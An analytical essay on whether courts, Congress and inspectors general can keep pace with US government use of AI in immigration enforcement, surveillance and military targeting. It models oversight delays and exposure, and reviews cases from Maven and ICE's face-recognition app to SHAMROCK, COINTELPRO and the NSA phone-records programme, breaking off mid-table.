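# Can courts, legislatures and inspectors general keep pace with government use of AI for surveillance and war?

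## What it means for a check to keep pace

A check is any institution or rule that lets one part of a government find out what another part is doing and make it stop, change or answer for it. In the United States, the main checks on agencies that spy and fight are the courts, Congress and inspectors general, officials inside an agency who audit and investigate it and report to its head and to Congress. Governments now use artificial intelligence to search personal records, recognise faces and propose military targets. An agency can put a new system into service within weeks or months, but a lawsuit, a statute or an inspector general's report often takes years. Whether the checks can keep pace depends on what takes up that time and on how much the agency does with the system in the meantime.

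The three institutions have unequal powers. A court can order an agency to stop a practice, but since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, its order (an injunction) can generally go only as far as needed to give relief to the people who sued (Congressional Research Service [CRS], *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*, 2026). Congress can outlaw a practice or cut off its funding, but only by passing a law. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which had let a single chamber or committee block an agency's plan (CRS, *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). An inspector general can demand records and publish findings but cannot compel the agency to act on them (CRS, *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*, 2026).

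### From governance lag to four delays

Long before AI, people complained that technology changes faster than legal institutions adapt, which scholars call the pacing problem. In the related Collingridge dilemma, a government can shape a technology easily while it is new, but does not yet know what effects it will have. By the time the effects appear, people have built so much around the technology that it is hard to control.

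AI shortens the time available to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, notes that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It gives the example of rules that sort AI models by the computing power used to train them. After some governments adopted such rules, developers found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which the rules don't count.

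In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) describes the lag more exactly. The paper is about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and mostly about their effect on jobs. Liu divides the lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time institutions then take to begin a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until help reaches the workers or regions that lost out. Liu counts a formal review or a change in an enforceable duty as a response, but "public statements and preliminary consultations alone do not end the lag."

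This scheme needs some adjusting when the government is the one using the technology. Liu's governments cannot see robot deployment well because nobody collects the right statistics. An intelligence agency knows perfectly well what it is running, and the obstacle is that it keeps the facts secret. The end point has to move too. Liu lets the opening of a formal review end the institutional lag, but a surveillance system usually goes on searching while the review is under way. So it makes more sense to keep the clock running until the practice changes, and to split the time into four delays:

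- *Discovery delay* is the time from the first use of a system to the moment someone outside the programme who can act learns of it.
- *Access delay* is the time from discovery until a court, committee or inspector takes up the matter and obtains the facts.
- *Decision delay* is the time from taking up the matter to a ruling, law or report.
- *Compliance delay* is the time from the decision until the practice changes.

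Total delay is the sum:

T = discovery + access + decision + compliance

Discovery is delayed mostly by secrecy, and several American surveillance programmes ran for years before they were discovered. Access can stall even after a programme becomes public. A person may sue only if they can show that the practice harms them (standing), and the government may withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security (the state-secrets privilege). Inspectors general can get access more easily because they can see agency records directly and issue subpoenas, though an agency head can in some cases block an audit on national security grounds (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, 2026). The time to a decision varies widely because a court can issue a temporary order early in a case and settle the legal question much later.

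People tend to forget compliance when judging whether a check keeps pace. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases in which courts had blocked a federal policy nationwide in roughly the first five months of the administration that took office in 2025. A year after the *CASA* ruling, 14 of those nationwide orders were still in effect. This is a weak measure of failure, since a few of the others ended because the challengers won by another route, but it does show that a court's decision can be undone. Inspectors general are tracking over 12,000 recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of these are surely recent, trivial, or disputed for good reason, so we can learn little from the total about how long an important one waits. But nothing in an inspector general's own powers limits the wait.

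T stops when the practice changes, so it leaves out any further wait for compensation or for the correction of a wrong record, which is the closest match here to Liu's distributive lag. Nobody can measure T for a programme that is still secret, either. Liu makes a similar point about coverage, that a sector can respond quickly to the deployments it sees and still lag badly if it sees only a small share of them. Averages from exposed programmes probably make the checks look faster than they are, because the averages omit the longest discovery delays.

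### Exposure

A year of delay matters far more if an agency uses a system a million times in that year than if it uses it twice. Exposure is the number of uses (searches, scans, strikes) that happen before a check takes effect. If use is constant at r per day and the delay is T days, exposure is r times T, so halving the delay halves the exposure.

New software rarely spreads at a constant rate, though. Suppose use starts at r₀ per day and doubles every d days. On day t the rate is r₀ × 2^(t/d), and adding up all the days from 0 to T gives

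exposure = r₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Here is an illustration with invented numbers: an agency begins with 100 uses a day, and use doubles every 91 days, or about once a quarter.

| Total delay | Exposure if use stays at 100 a day | Exposure if use doubles every 91 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (182 days) | 18,200 | about 39,000 |
| 12 months (364 days) | 36,400 | about 197,000 |
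| 18 months (546 days) | 54,600 | about 827,000 |
| 24 months (728 days) | 72,800 | about 3.3 million |

Shortening a check's delay from 24 months to 6 reduces the number of uses before it takes effect by a factor of four if use is constant, and by a factor of about 85 if use doubles every three months. In the doubling case, half of the 3.3 million uses over 24 months fall in the last three, so an agency that then drags out compliance for another three months doubles the total. The growth rate hardly matters for a very fast check, because after 30 days there have been about 3,400 uses with doubling and 3,000 with constant use.

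Real growth levels off. If use in the same illustration kept doubling for one year and then held steady, a 24-month delay would produce about 780,000 uses. Cutting the delay to 6 months would then reduce exposure by a factor of about 20 instead of 85, which is still far more than the fourfold cut in the delay. Exposure also counts every use equally, so a thousand searches of a licence-plate database and a thousand air strikes have the same exposure, even though the air strikes are far more serious.

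### Three tests of keeping pace

A check keeps pace if T is short enough for it to take effect before irreversible harm occurs, before the agency replaces the version under review, and before the agency comes to depend on the system. It doesn't need to match the agency day for day, and no check will. The timing of these three events varies widely between systems, and a check can come before one of them but after another.

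In war, a check has the tightest deadline when the harm can't be undone. After a strike on the wrong building, a review that begins once the system is in use can only prevent the next one. For uses like this, only prior approval, which requires an independent body to agree before a system or operation starts, comes in time for the first case. In the formula, prior approval reduces both T and exposure to zero. Some surveillance harms are easier to undo. An agency can delete a record it should never have collected, but it can't easily make up for the months someone spent in detention because of a false match.

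Replacing a model matters most for technical findings. In January 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, ordered that the latest frontier AI models reach its forces within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If suppliers release new models every few months and the department keeps to that rule, an audit that takes a year will measure the error rate of a model that operators have largely stopped using. The agency can then answer, perhaps truthfully, that the new version fixed the problem, and the auditor has to start again. Legal findings last longer, so a slow check can pass this test on legality even if it fails on accuracy. If a court holds that officers need a warrant before they run a certain kind of search, the holding also applies to next year's model.

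Dependence is the Collingridge dilemma within a single agency. Once staff have moved to other work and the old tools have lapsed, stopping the system means stopping the job it does. Judges weigh the disruption an order would cause, and legislators do the same when they vote on funding, so an agency's case for keeping a system gets stronger the longer the agency uses it, whether or not the system was lawful to begin with. The date of this deadline is the hardest of the three to identify, because nobody announces when an agency can no longer do without a system.

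### Police patrols and fire alarms

A check starts with somebody finding out what an agency has done. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways Congress can arrange for that, and political scientists still use the terms it coined. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do on its own initiative, hoping to catch violations and discourage others. Annual budget hearings are an example. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek remedies from the agency, the courts or Congress itself, and then waits for someone to do so.

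McCubbins and Schwartz argued that an apparently idle Congress may be overseeing agencies rather well, though many observers at the time took the scarcity of patrols as a sign that it had given up on oversight. Magazinnik's lecture slides for the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process* set out their reasoning step by step. Members of Congress want re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Patrols take time and mostly turn up matters that no voter cares about. Alarms shift the work of monitoring to the people who complain and lead members straight to the problems their constituents care about, so a sensible legislator prefers them.

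This sometimes works. In 2014 news outlets and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that veterans had died while waiting for care, and Congress investigated and passed a law the same year. The Congressional Research Service uses the episode as its example of a fire alarm. Patients and their families knew they were waiting and had every reason to say so.

When surveillance is secret, the people best placed to complain usually don't know that an agency has searched their records. The alarm then has to come from an employee or contractor who is willing to take a risk, or from a journalist who finds one. Alarms are an imperfect check even when people do know. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) reviews work on what happens when the person raising the alarm has interests of their own. An agency's clients complain when it wrongly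 refuses them something, and keep quiet when it wrongly grants it. For an AI system that flags suspects, this suggests that complaints will reveal some of the false matches and almost none of the suspects it misses. Listeners also learn to ignore people who raise the alarm too often. In the electoral setting that Cameron and Gordon model, alarms from a politician's challengers inform voters only if voters can check them with almost no effort; otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. Classification creates much the same difficulty, because the public can't see the documents that would settle the argument.

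Patrols avoid these faults, but a fixed number of reviews covers a shrinking share of a growing system. If an inspector reviews 1,000 uses every quarter of the doubling system from the illustration, that is nearly 8 percent of all uses in the first quarter and about 0.06 percent in the eighth. A random thousand still gives as good an estimate of a common error as it did at the start, but it will almost certainly miss an abuse that touches a few dozen people. An agency that builds its own AI system also decides what the system logs, and therefore what a patrol can later inspect. Rachel Potter, whose 2019 book on agency rule-making Magazinnik contrasts with McCubbins and Schwartz, makes the broader point that agencies respond to the procedures their overseers impose and can use them for their own ends.

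Some recent proposals try to combine the two methods. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that legislators receive notice within 72 hours when a military authorises an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would serve as the alarm, and closed-session questioning of the officials who reviewed the weapon would serve as the patrol.

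## How quickly governments put AI into use

The delay in any check counts from a system's first use, and how much happens before the check depends on how fast use grows. Before first use, an American agency needs legal authority for what it plans to do, money, a contract with a supplier, a security approval and, if the system handles personal data, a privacy assessment. It then has to get the tool to the staff who will use it. Congress controls the legal authority and the money. The executive branch runs the other steps, so usually nobody outside it reviews a particular system before it is used.

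### From wish to use

Agencies often don't have to wait for new legal authority to use AI, because they can rely on powers they already have. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, points out that immigration agencies acquired their AI tools through ordinary purchases under existing immigration law.

Funding takes longer, because agencies begin preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They therefore have to guess what AI will be able to do by the time the money arrives. A central fund for modernising technology has paid for more than 60 projects outside that cycle, but applicants must produce extensive documents and usually have to pay the money back.

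Federal purchasing rules then govern the contract. A cloud service needs security authorisation under a government-wide programme called FedRAMP and the agency's own "authorisation to operate". The government designed both for software that changes little, and a major change usually means another assessment. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that waiting for FedRAMP had delayed their purchases of generative AI, according to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), a report to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

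Before an agency starts using a new system, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires it to assess how the system will collect, use and share personal data. The White House budget office also requires testing and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, which roughly means AI whose output is the main basis for a decision affecting someone's rights or safety.

An agency rarely has to go through all of this from the beginning. Four common routes are shorter:

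| Route | What the agency skips or reuses | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a commercial product | Building the tool; often the supplier's existing security authorisation | Its own security approval; privacy assessment |
| Add a feature to an existing contract | A new competition and, below the contract's spending ceiling, a new contract | Privacy assessment, if the feature changes how the agency handles personal data |
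| Update a model | Nearly everything | Security reassessment, if the change is major |
| Join databases it already holds | Collecting the data | Privacy assessment of the combined system |

Governments can put AI into use very quickly by buying it from companies. On 9 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Google's Gemini, and all military service members could use it immediately (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Governments can also get a company's AI through an existing contract with another company. Brookings, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, notes that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military got Claude through its contract with the data firm Palantir.

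Model updates are quicker still, if the agency can avoid repeating the security assessment. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered that new frontier models reach the forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He addressed the assessment obstacle in the same memo by setting up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and by pressing offices to accept each other's security approvals quickly. He also made it easier to join databases. His chief digital and AI officer may now order the release of any departmental data to cleared staff with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal.

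Rule-writers can take shortcuts as well. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civil government, took two rounds of comment on drafts of a standard contract clause for AI. It then issued the clause in autumn 2026 as a "deviation" from its own regulations instead of finishing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause lets the government suspend a language model at any time and gives the supplier seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or accuracy. Issuing a clause this way is much faster than passing a statute. But the supplier reports to the agency that is using the model, and the GSA can rescind the clause as easily as it issued it.

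### What the federal inventories count

Since a 2020 executive order, civil agencies have had to publish lists of their AI uses. Brookings found that they reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The total roughly tripled in 2024 and rose another 69 percent in 2025. In the 2025 lists, the Department of Homeland Security reported 86 uses that support law enforcement, and the Justice Department reported 170.

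Part of this growth comes from better reporting. The budget office clarified its instructions in both 2024 and 2025, and nine agencies reported for the first time in 2025. Some offices listed the same tool several times or included ordinary statistical software. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a stated status were still pilots or had not yet started. The lists also omit the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses, which are exempt. The totals therefore show that use is growing but are a poor measure of how fast. They are an even worse measure of how much people are exposed to these systems, because each system counts as one use however often staff run it.

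Auditors have found the entries unreliable. In December 2023, the GAO told the Department of Veterans Affairs that its list of AI uses lacked required information and contained errors. The department's reported uses rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024, but by September 2025 it still had not acted on the GAO's recommendation, Harris testified.

More than 85 percent of the entries for high-impact uses already in operation in 2025, the ones that matter most for rights, lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk. Under the Biden administration, the high-impact label covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed it to systems that are the principal basis for one. Of the thousand or so uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 had lost the label, including nine law-enforcement uses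 at the Justice Department, and eight had gained it. Agencies also interpreted the new test differently, even within the same department. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked any use that was not the principal basis for a decision as not high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on such uses.

According to Mackler, records that advocacy groups obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that ICE was operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23, leaving out nearly half. The same records show 62 active systems at Customs and Border Protection, which now lists about 60, so this kind of gap can close. But the Department of Homeland Security still decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to publish.

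Researchers have started looking for ways to measure government AI use without relying on agencies' own reports. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on about 3,000 public documents from American and Chinese government sources. The detector flagged almost nothing in 2021. By 2026 it flagged about 5 percent of the text in an average American document and 10 percent in *Military Review*, a US Army journal. The journal's figure is limited evidence of AI use in the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventories. The method can be fooled, and it can detect AI writing in public documents but not other uses, such as choosing whom to arrest.

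### Immigration enforcement

ICE has combined several of the short routes to putting AI into use. Its ImmigrationOS platform merges government records with commercial data to help staff decide whom to pursue first. By October 2026, the agency was linking its investigation and deportation branches, along with data from other agencies, through a common data and AI layer, and had deployed 12 AI applications (Kimery 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*). Once the systems connect, a record made for one purpose can be used for another. Court records from Maine show that ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening (Kimery 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*).

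Mobile Fortify, the agency's face-recognition app, shows how quickly one tool can spread. It started from technology for border crossings and searches databases that the Department of Homeland Security already had. Within six months of the change of administration in January 2025, the department had repurposed it for agents inside the country, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Techdirt is openly hostile to the programme, but it makes the specific complaint that the department launched the app without the privacy assessment required by law, and that the assessment was still missing in June 2026.

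By then ICE was planning to give a version of the app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) reported on 5 June in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. When an officer scans a face, the app compares it with more than 250 million federal records. It then shows either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority or a code for getting more information from ICE. Two weeks later Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some police forces already had it. The app had spread from the border to federal agents on the street, and then to local police, in about 17 months. Local use is also harder to oversee, because each police force answers to its own local and state authorities.

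Mobile Fortify was not the first immigration tool that the government put into use before finishing the paperwork. The agency that decides asylum claims uses a text-analysis tool to flag applications for extra scrutiny, and it expanded the tool nationwide before anyone had approved the privacy assessment, Mackler writes. Applicants don't learn that the software flagged them, and officers need special permission to raise its findings in an interview, so applicants are unlikely to complain about a mistaken flag.

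ICE has hired 13 companies to trace people for enforcement using commercial data and AI-assisted research. Each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, for a total of 650,000. At that rate, a review that took a year would finish after the companies had handled 7.8 million cases. Actual volumes may be far lower, but the contracts allow ICE to reach that level without buying anything new.

ICE also plans to spend more than $100 million on a network of analysts to process identity queries, some of them biometric, for its field offices, according to *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (Kimery, 2026). So people still do a good deal of this work.

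### Maven, from pilot to standing programme

The military's best-known AI system took much longer to become permanent. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect and track objects and people in surveillance footage, so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. The present version, the Maven Smart System, is a Palantir product that combines many data feeds on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the main dates:

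- In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, initially to serve five combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a particular function).
- In May 2025 it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.
- On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", with its own stable funding, by the end of September.

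Every combatant command already used Maven when Feinberg gave the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). About 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), and much of the increase followed the start of the war with Iran. These figures count people rather than targets, so exposure may have grown faster or slower.

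Feinberg wrote that formal status would bring Maven rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. If so, they will arrive about nine years after the project began and after the whole military adopted the system. He also allowed the research and engineering office to reschedule any step of the transition that would "negatively impact delivery" of Maven to the forces, so delivery takes priority. That office also takes over security approval for Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which means the office will both advance the programme and decide whether it is secure enough.

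Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer, called the timetable aggressive but told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing because people like it. Its popularity also makes the Pentagon more dependent on it, since each older system it replaces makes it harder to go back. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

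### "Any lawful use"

AI companies' terms usually forbid some uses of their models, and for military customers those terms can be stricter than the law. Hegseth's January memo told the department to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July 2026. Under that language, according to Defense One (2026), the military's use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that it applies to force in general.

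Anthropic would not loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the administration declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, a decision Anthropic has fought in court. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then made deals with other firms that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. It also reports that in October it was unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, and that the military had struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude from critical systems. A court would probably have even more trouble making the department stop using a model it wants to keep.

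The memo also discourages delay. Hegseth told his AI office to measure how fast projects deploy, rank them by speed and impact, and report each month to his deputy. Future funding will depend mainly on measures of use and mission impact. A programme manager who holds a system back for three more months of testing will look worse on speed and may lose funding. The memo also calls for tests of model "objectivity" and for mission results, but it contains no comparable ranking for errors.

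### What slows adoption

Civil agencies have trouble hiring people who can build or supervise AI. According to Brookings, only about 1,600 of the 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills, and the government has posted just 160 full-time AI jobs since the start of 2025. Staff cuts in 2025 probably removed some recent recruits, because new employees are the easiest to dismiss. Several technologists who had successfully expanded pilot projects told Brookings how important it was that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. Brookings infers that without such backing, even talented staff may fall back on safer, more familiar methods. Getting clearance to survey users about a tool can take six to nine months.

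Old systems cause problems even when new software works. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation in which software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no process for handling the flags. The Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it is short of secure computing power, which officials call one of their biggest challenges.

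These obstacles slow some agencies more than others. Eleven small agencies together reported 60 uses of AI in 2025, about 2 percent of the total, while large agencies averaged 211 each. The shortage of staff holds back a small benefits office far more than it does ICE or the Pentagon, which can hire contractors and have leaders demanding speed. Ordinary bureaucratic delay therefore slows AI least in the agencies where a mistaken use can get someone detained or killed.

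### The case for speed, and the reply

There is a serious argument that governments should adopt AI faster. Bullock, Hammond and Krier borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free society, on this view, needs a state strong enough to govern and a society strong enough to restrain it. Very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. If companies and other private groups gain powerful AI while agencies keep their old methods, the state loses legitimacy and the ability to govern, which Bullock and his colleagues call an "absent Leviathan". If agencies gain powerful AI without restraint, the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that can watch and control everyone.

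*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said the department under-deployed AI in the past. Hegseth argues in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That may be true in a war with an equally advanced enemy, but he doesn't estimate either risk, and he applies the conclusion to office software as well as to weapons.

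Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that many limits on American government never appeared in a statute, because the government had too few people to do everything the law allowed. Congress wrote broad laws with harsh penalties on the assumption that agencies would pursue only the worst cases, and the Supreme Court has accepted that agencies must choose. If software can find every visa overstay and prepare every enforcement action, total punishment rises far beyond what Congress expected, without any change in the law. Rozenshtein grants that such a system might treat people more consistently than human officials do. His argument concerns the government's power, so it holds even if the software makes no mistakes.

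Both sides could accept fast adoption with firm limits, and Bullock and colleagues recommend human oversight and technical safeguards. In practice, they disagree over how much the limits would slow adoption. Mackler proposes suspending any system that lacks a completed, public privacy assessment, and notes that this needs no new law. For a system like Mobile Fortify, the delay might have been a few weeks or many months, which would have given someone time to document what the app did before agents used it on the street.

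AI can also make abuses less likely to come to light, because the staff of a secret programme are often the only people who can report them, and AI lets an agency run the programme with far fewer staff. Rozenshtein says 20 people with Maven can now do work that once took 2,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a secret programme has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting an abuse to someone who can act. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. With 20 people it is about 2 percent. The true gap could be narrower, because real employees influence one another and a member of a small team may see more of the programme than one clerk among thousands.

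## How long past surveillance programmes stayed hidden

Governments seldom announce secret surveillance programmes, so the public usually learns of them through a leak, a theft, a reporter or an official investigation. Four American cases have left enough records to show how long that takes. The first covers two related programmes run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. SHAMROCK copied telegrams, and MINARET picked out the messages of particular Americans. The second case is COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against domestic political groups. The third is Stellar Wind, which intercepted communications without warrants after the attacks of September 2001. The fourth is the bulk collection of phone records, which means gathering a whole population's records to search later.

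| Programme | Began | Became public | Ended | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | August 1975, *New York Times*; details from a Senate committee in November | May 1975 | 30 years |
| MINARET and earlier watch lists | Early 1960s; formal charter July 1969 | August 1975, *New York Times*; details from the same committee in October | Autumn 1973 | About 13 years |
| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | March 1971, burglars took FBI files; December 1973, an NBC reporter revealed the programme itself | April 1971 | 17 years |
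| Stellar Wind | October 2001 | December 2005, *New York Times* | January 2007 | 4 years |
| Phone records | Late 2001 on the president's authority; May 2006 under a court order | June 2013, the *Guardian*, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden | November 2015 | 7 years from the court order, nearly 12 from the start |

### Telegrams and watch lists

SHAMROCK carried on a wartime arrangement under which telegraph companies gave military censors copies of foreign messages. In August 1945 the Army asked RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union to continue in peacetime. The companies agreed even though their lawyers advised that this would be illegal, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. In the programme's later years,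 NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month.

For almost two decades, people sorted the telegrams by hand from microfilm and paper tape, and there were too many to select by content. RCA Global then moved to magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search the company's traffic by computer, including for the names of Americans on a watch list. This made the programme far more intrusive, but it looked the same from outside. The companies went on handing over telegrams and never learned that the NSA was looking for anything except foreign traffic.

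Western Union came close to discovering the programme in February 1968, when a vice-president noticed a microfilm machine in the transmission room. The company asked the courier who used the machine what it was for, and he replied that he was from the Department of Defense and didn't know. The NSA went on receiving the company's messages to one foreign country until 1972.

Investigators with legal powers also had trouble finding hidden programmes. Snider, in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, describes how he and another committee staff member tracked down NSA retirees in 1975. The retirees complained about parking spaces and colleagues cheating on time sheets, but none knew of any surveillance of Americans. The breakthrough came in May, when the committee received the "family jewels", a compilation of possible abuses that CIA employees had reported to their director.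 It mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams.

The NSA took weeks to answer questions about the office and then offered to brief only two senators. On 8 August the *New York Times* reported that the agency had eavesdropped on Americans' international communications, apparently after a leak from the committee or its staff. The NSA now wanted to explain its side and gave a briefing within the month. Church read the staff's account into the public record on 6 November, over President Ford's objections. The Secretary of Defense had already ended SHAMROCK on 15 May. A senior NSA official told the committee that the programme had lost its value and that the risk of exposure had grown.

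The watch lists contained names that other agencies, especially the FBI, asked the NSA to look for in the communications it intercepted. At first they concerned travel to Cuba and threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army asked for evidence of foreign influence on antiwar and civil rights groups, and about 1,200 Americans appeared on the resulting list over the next six years. The NSA sent out roughly 2,000 reports based on the American names. The committee found no evidence in these reports of significant foreign support or control.

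In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups that had no link to a foreign power. The ruling did not mention the programme but put it in doubt. The following year, prosecutors in a criminal case had to ask the NSA whether it had intercepted the defendants' communications, and learned that it had. The government dropped the case to avoid revealing how, and the attorney general told the NSA to stop passing such material to the FBI and the Secret Service. The agency closed the lists that autumn, nearly two years before the public heard of them.

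### A burglary in Pennsylvania

The FBI's COINTELPRO was nominally a counterintelligence programme, but it went well beyond collecting information. According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), the Bureau took techniques it had developed against foreign spies and used them on Americans. It started with the Communist Party in 1956 and later added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and other white "hate groups", black nationalists and the "New Left". Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. Headquarters approved 2,370 actions over nearly 15 years, about 13 a month.

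On 8 March 1971 antiwar activists broke into the FBI's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole about 1,000 documents. WHYY's *After exposing FBI's agenda against left in '71, burglars leave the shadows* reports that the *New York Times* and others returned the copies they received to the FBI, while the *Washington Post* printed them. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended all the COINTELPRO programmes on 27 April, 50 days after the break-in.

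The name COINTELPRO appeared on one stolen page, but the public still didn't know what it was. The NBC reporter Carl Stern requested records about it under the Freedom of Information Act and got them only after an 18-month lawsuit. The reference site Today in Civil Liberties History dates the first disclosure of the programme itself to 6 December 1973, more than two and a half years after it officially ended.

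Even that end date is a little uncertain. Hoover's order let agents go on proposing similar actions in exceptional circumstances, as long as they filed each one under the individual case. The Church Committee found three such actions after April 1971. Ruling out others would have required searching more than 500,000 case files.

### After September 2001

In the weeks after the 11 September attacks, the White House asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more. He replied that it could do nothing more within its existing authority, then set out what it could do with greater authority. What he described became the basis of the programme, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the inspectors general of five agencies. President Bush signed an authorisation on 4 October 2001 and renewed the programme about every 45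 days. One part of it let the NSA intercept international communications without a court order if it had reasonable grounds to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group.

In 2004 senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI considered resigning over the legality of parts of the surveillance programme. The White House modified it, and the public heard nothing about the dispute. The *New York Times* published its story in December 2005, after holding it for about a year at the administration's request, so roughly a quarter of the four years of secrecy came after reporters had the story. The administration then acknowledged only what the newspaper had described. It did not admit until August 2007, seven months after the programme closed, that the president had authorised other activities too.

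One of those activities was the bulk collection of phone records. In May 2006 the government changed the programme's legal basis to an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which meets in secret and rules on intelligence surveillance. Certain telephone companies had to supply nearly all their call records every day (Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, 2014). The records held the numbers, date, time and length of each call but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

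An analyst could start a search from a phone number that officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The search could then extend to that number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If everyone in the chain had 50 contacts, with no overlap, one search would return 127,550 numbers (50 + 2,500 + 125,000).

The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. Outsiders could not assess this until the programme became public, so secrecy delayed both the evidence on its usefulness and the argument about its legality.

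The Church Committee concluded that many abusive programmes had ended only when Congress or the press revealed them or threatened to, though it also found a few that agencies stopped after internal reviews. SHAMROCK, MINARET and COINTELPRO had all closed before the public knew what they were, but two later programmes continued after they were exposed, Stellar Wind for 13 months after the *Times* story and the phone programme for 29 months after Snowden's leak. This is probably partly because the newer programmes had written legal approval, which officials could defend in public. COINTELPRO had no comparable approval, and the FBI ended it when its secrecy was at risk.

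### Where the 114 months went

The phone programme has the clearest dates for splitting up the delay. Counting by calendar month from the first court order:

| Stage | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the public learned of it | May 2006 | June 2013 | 85 |
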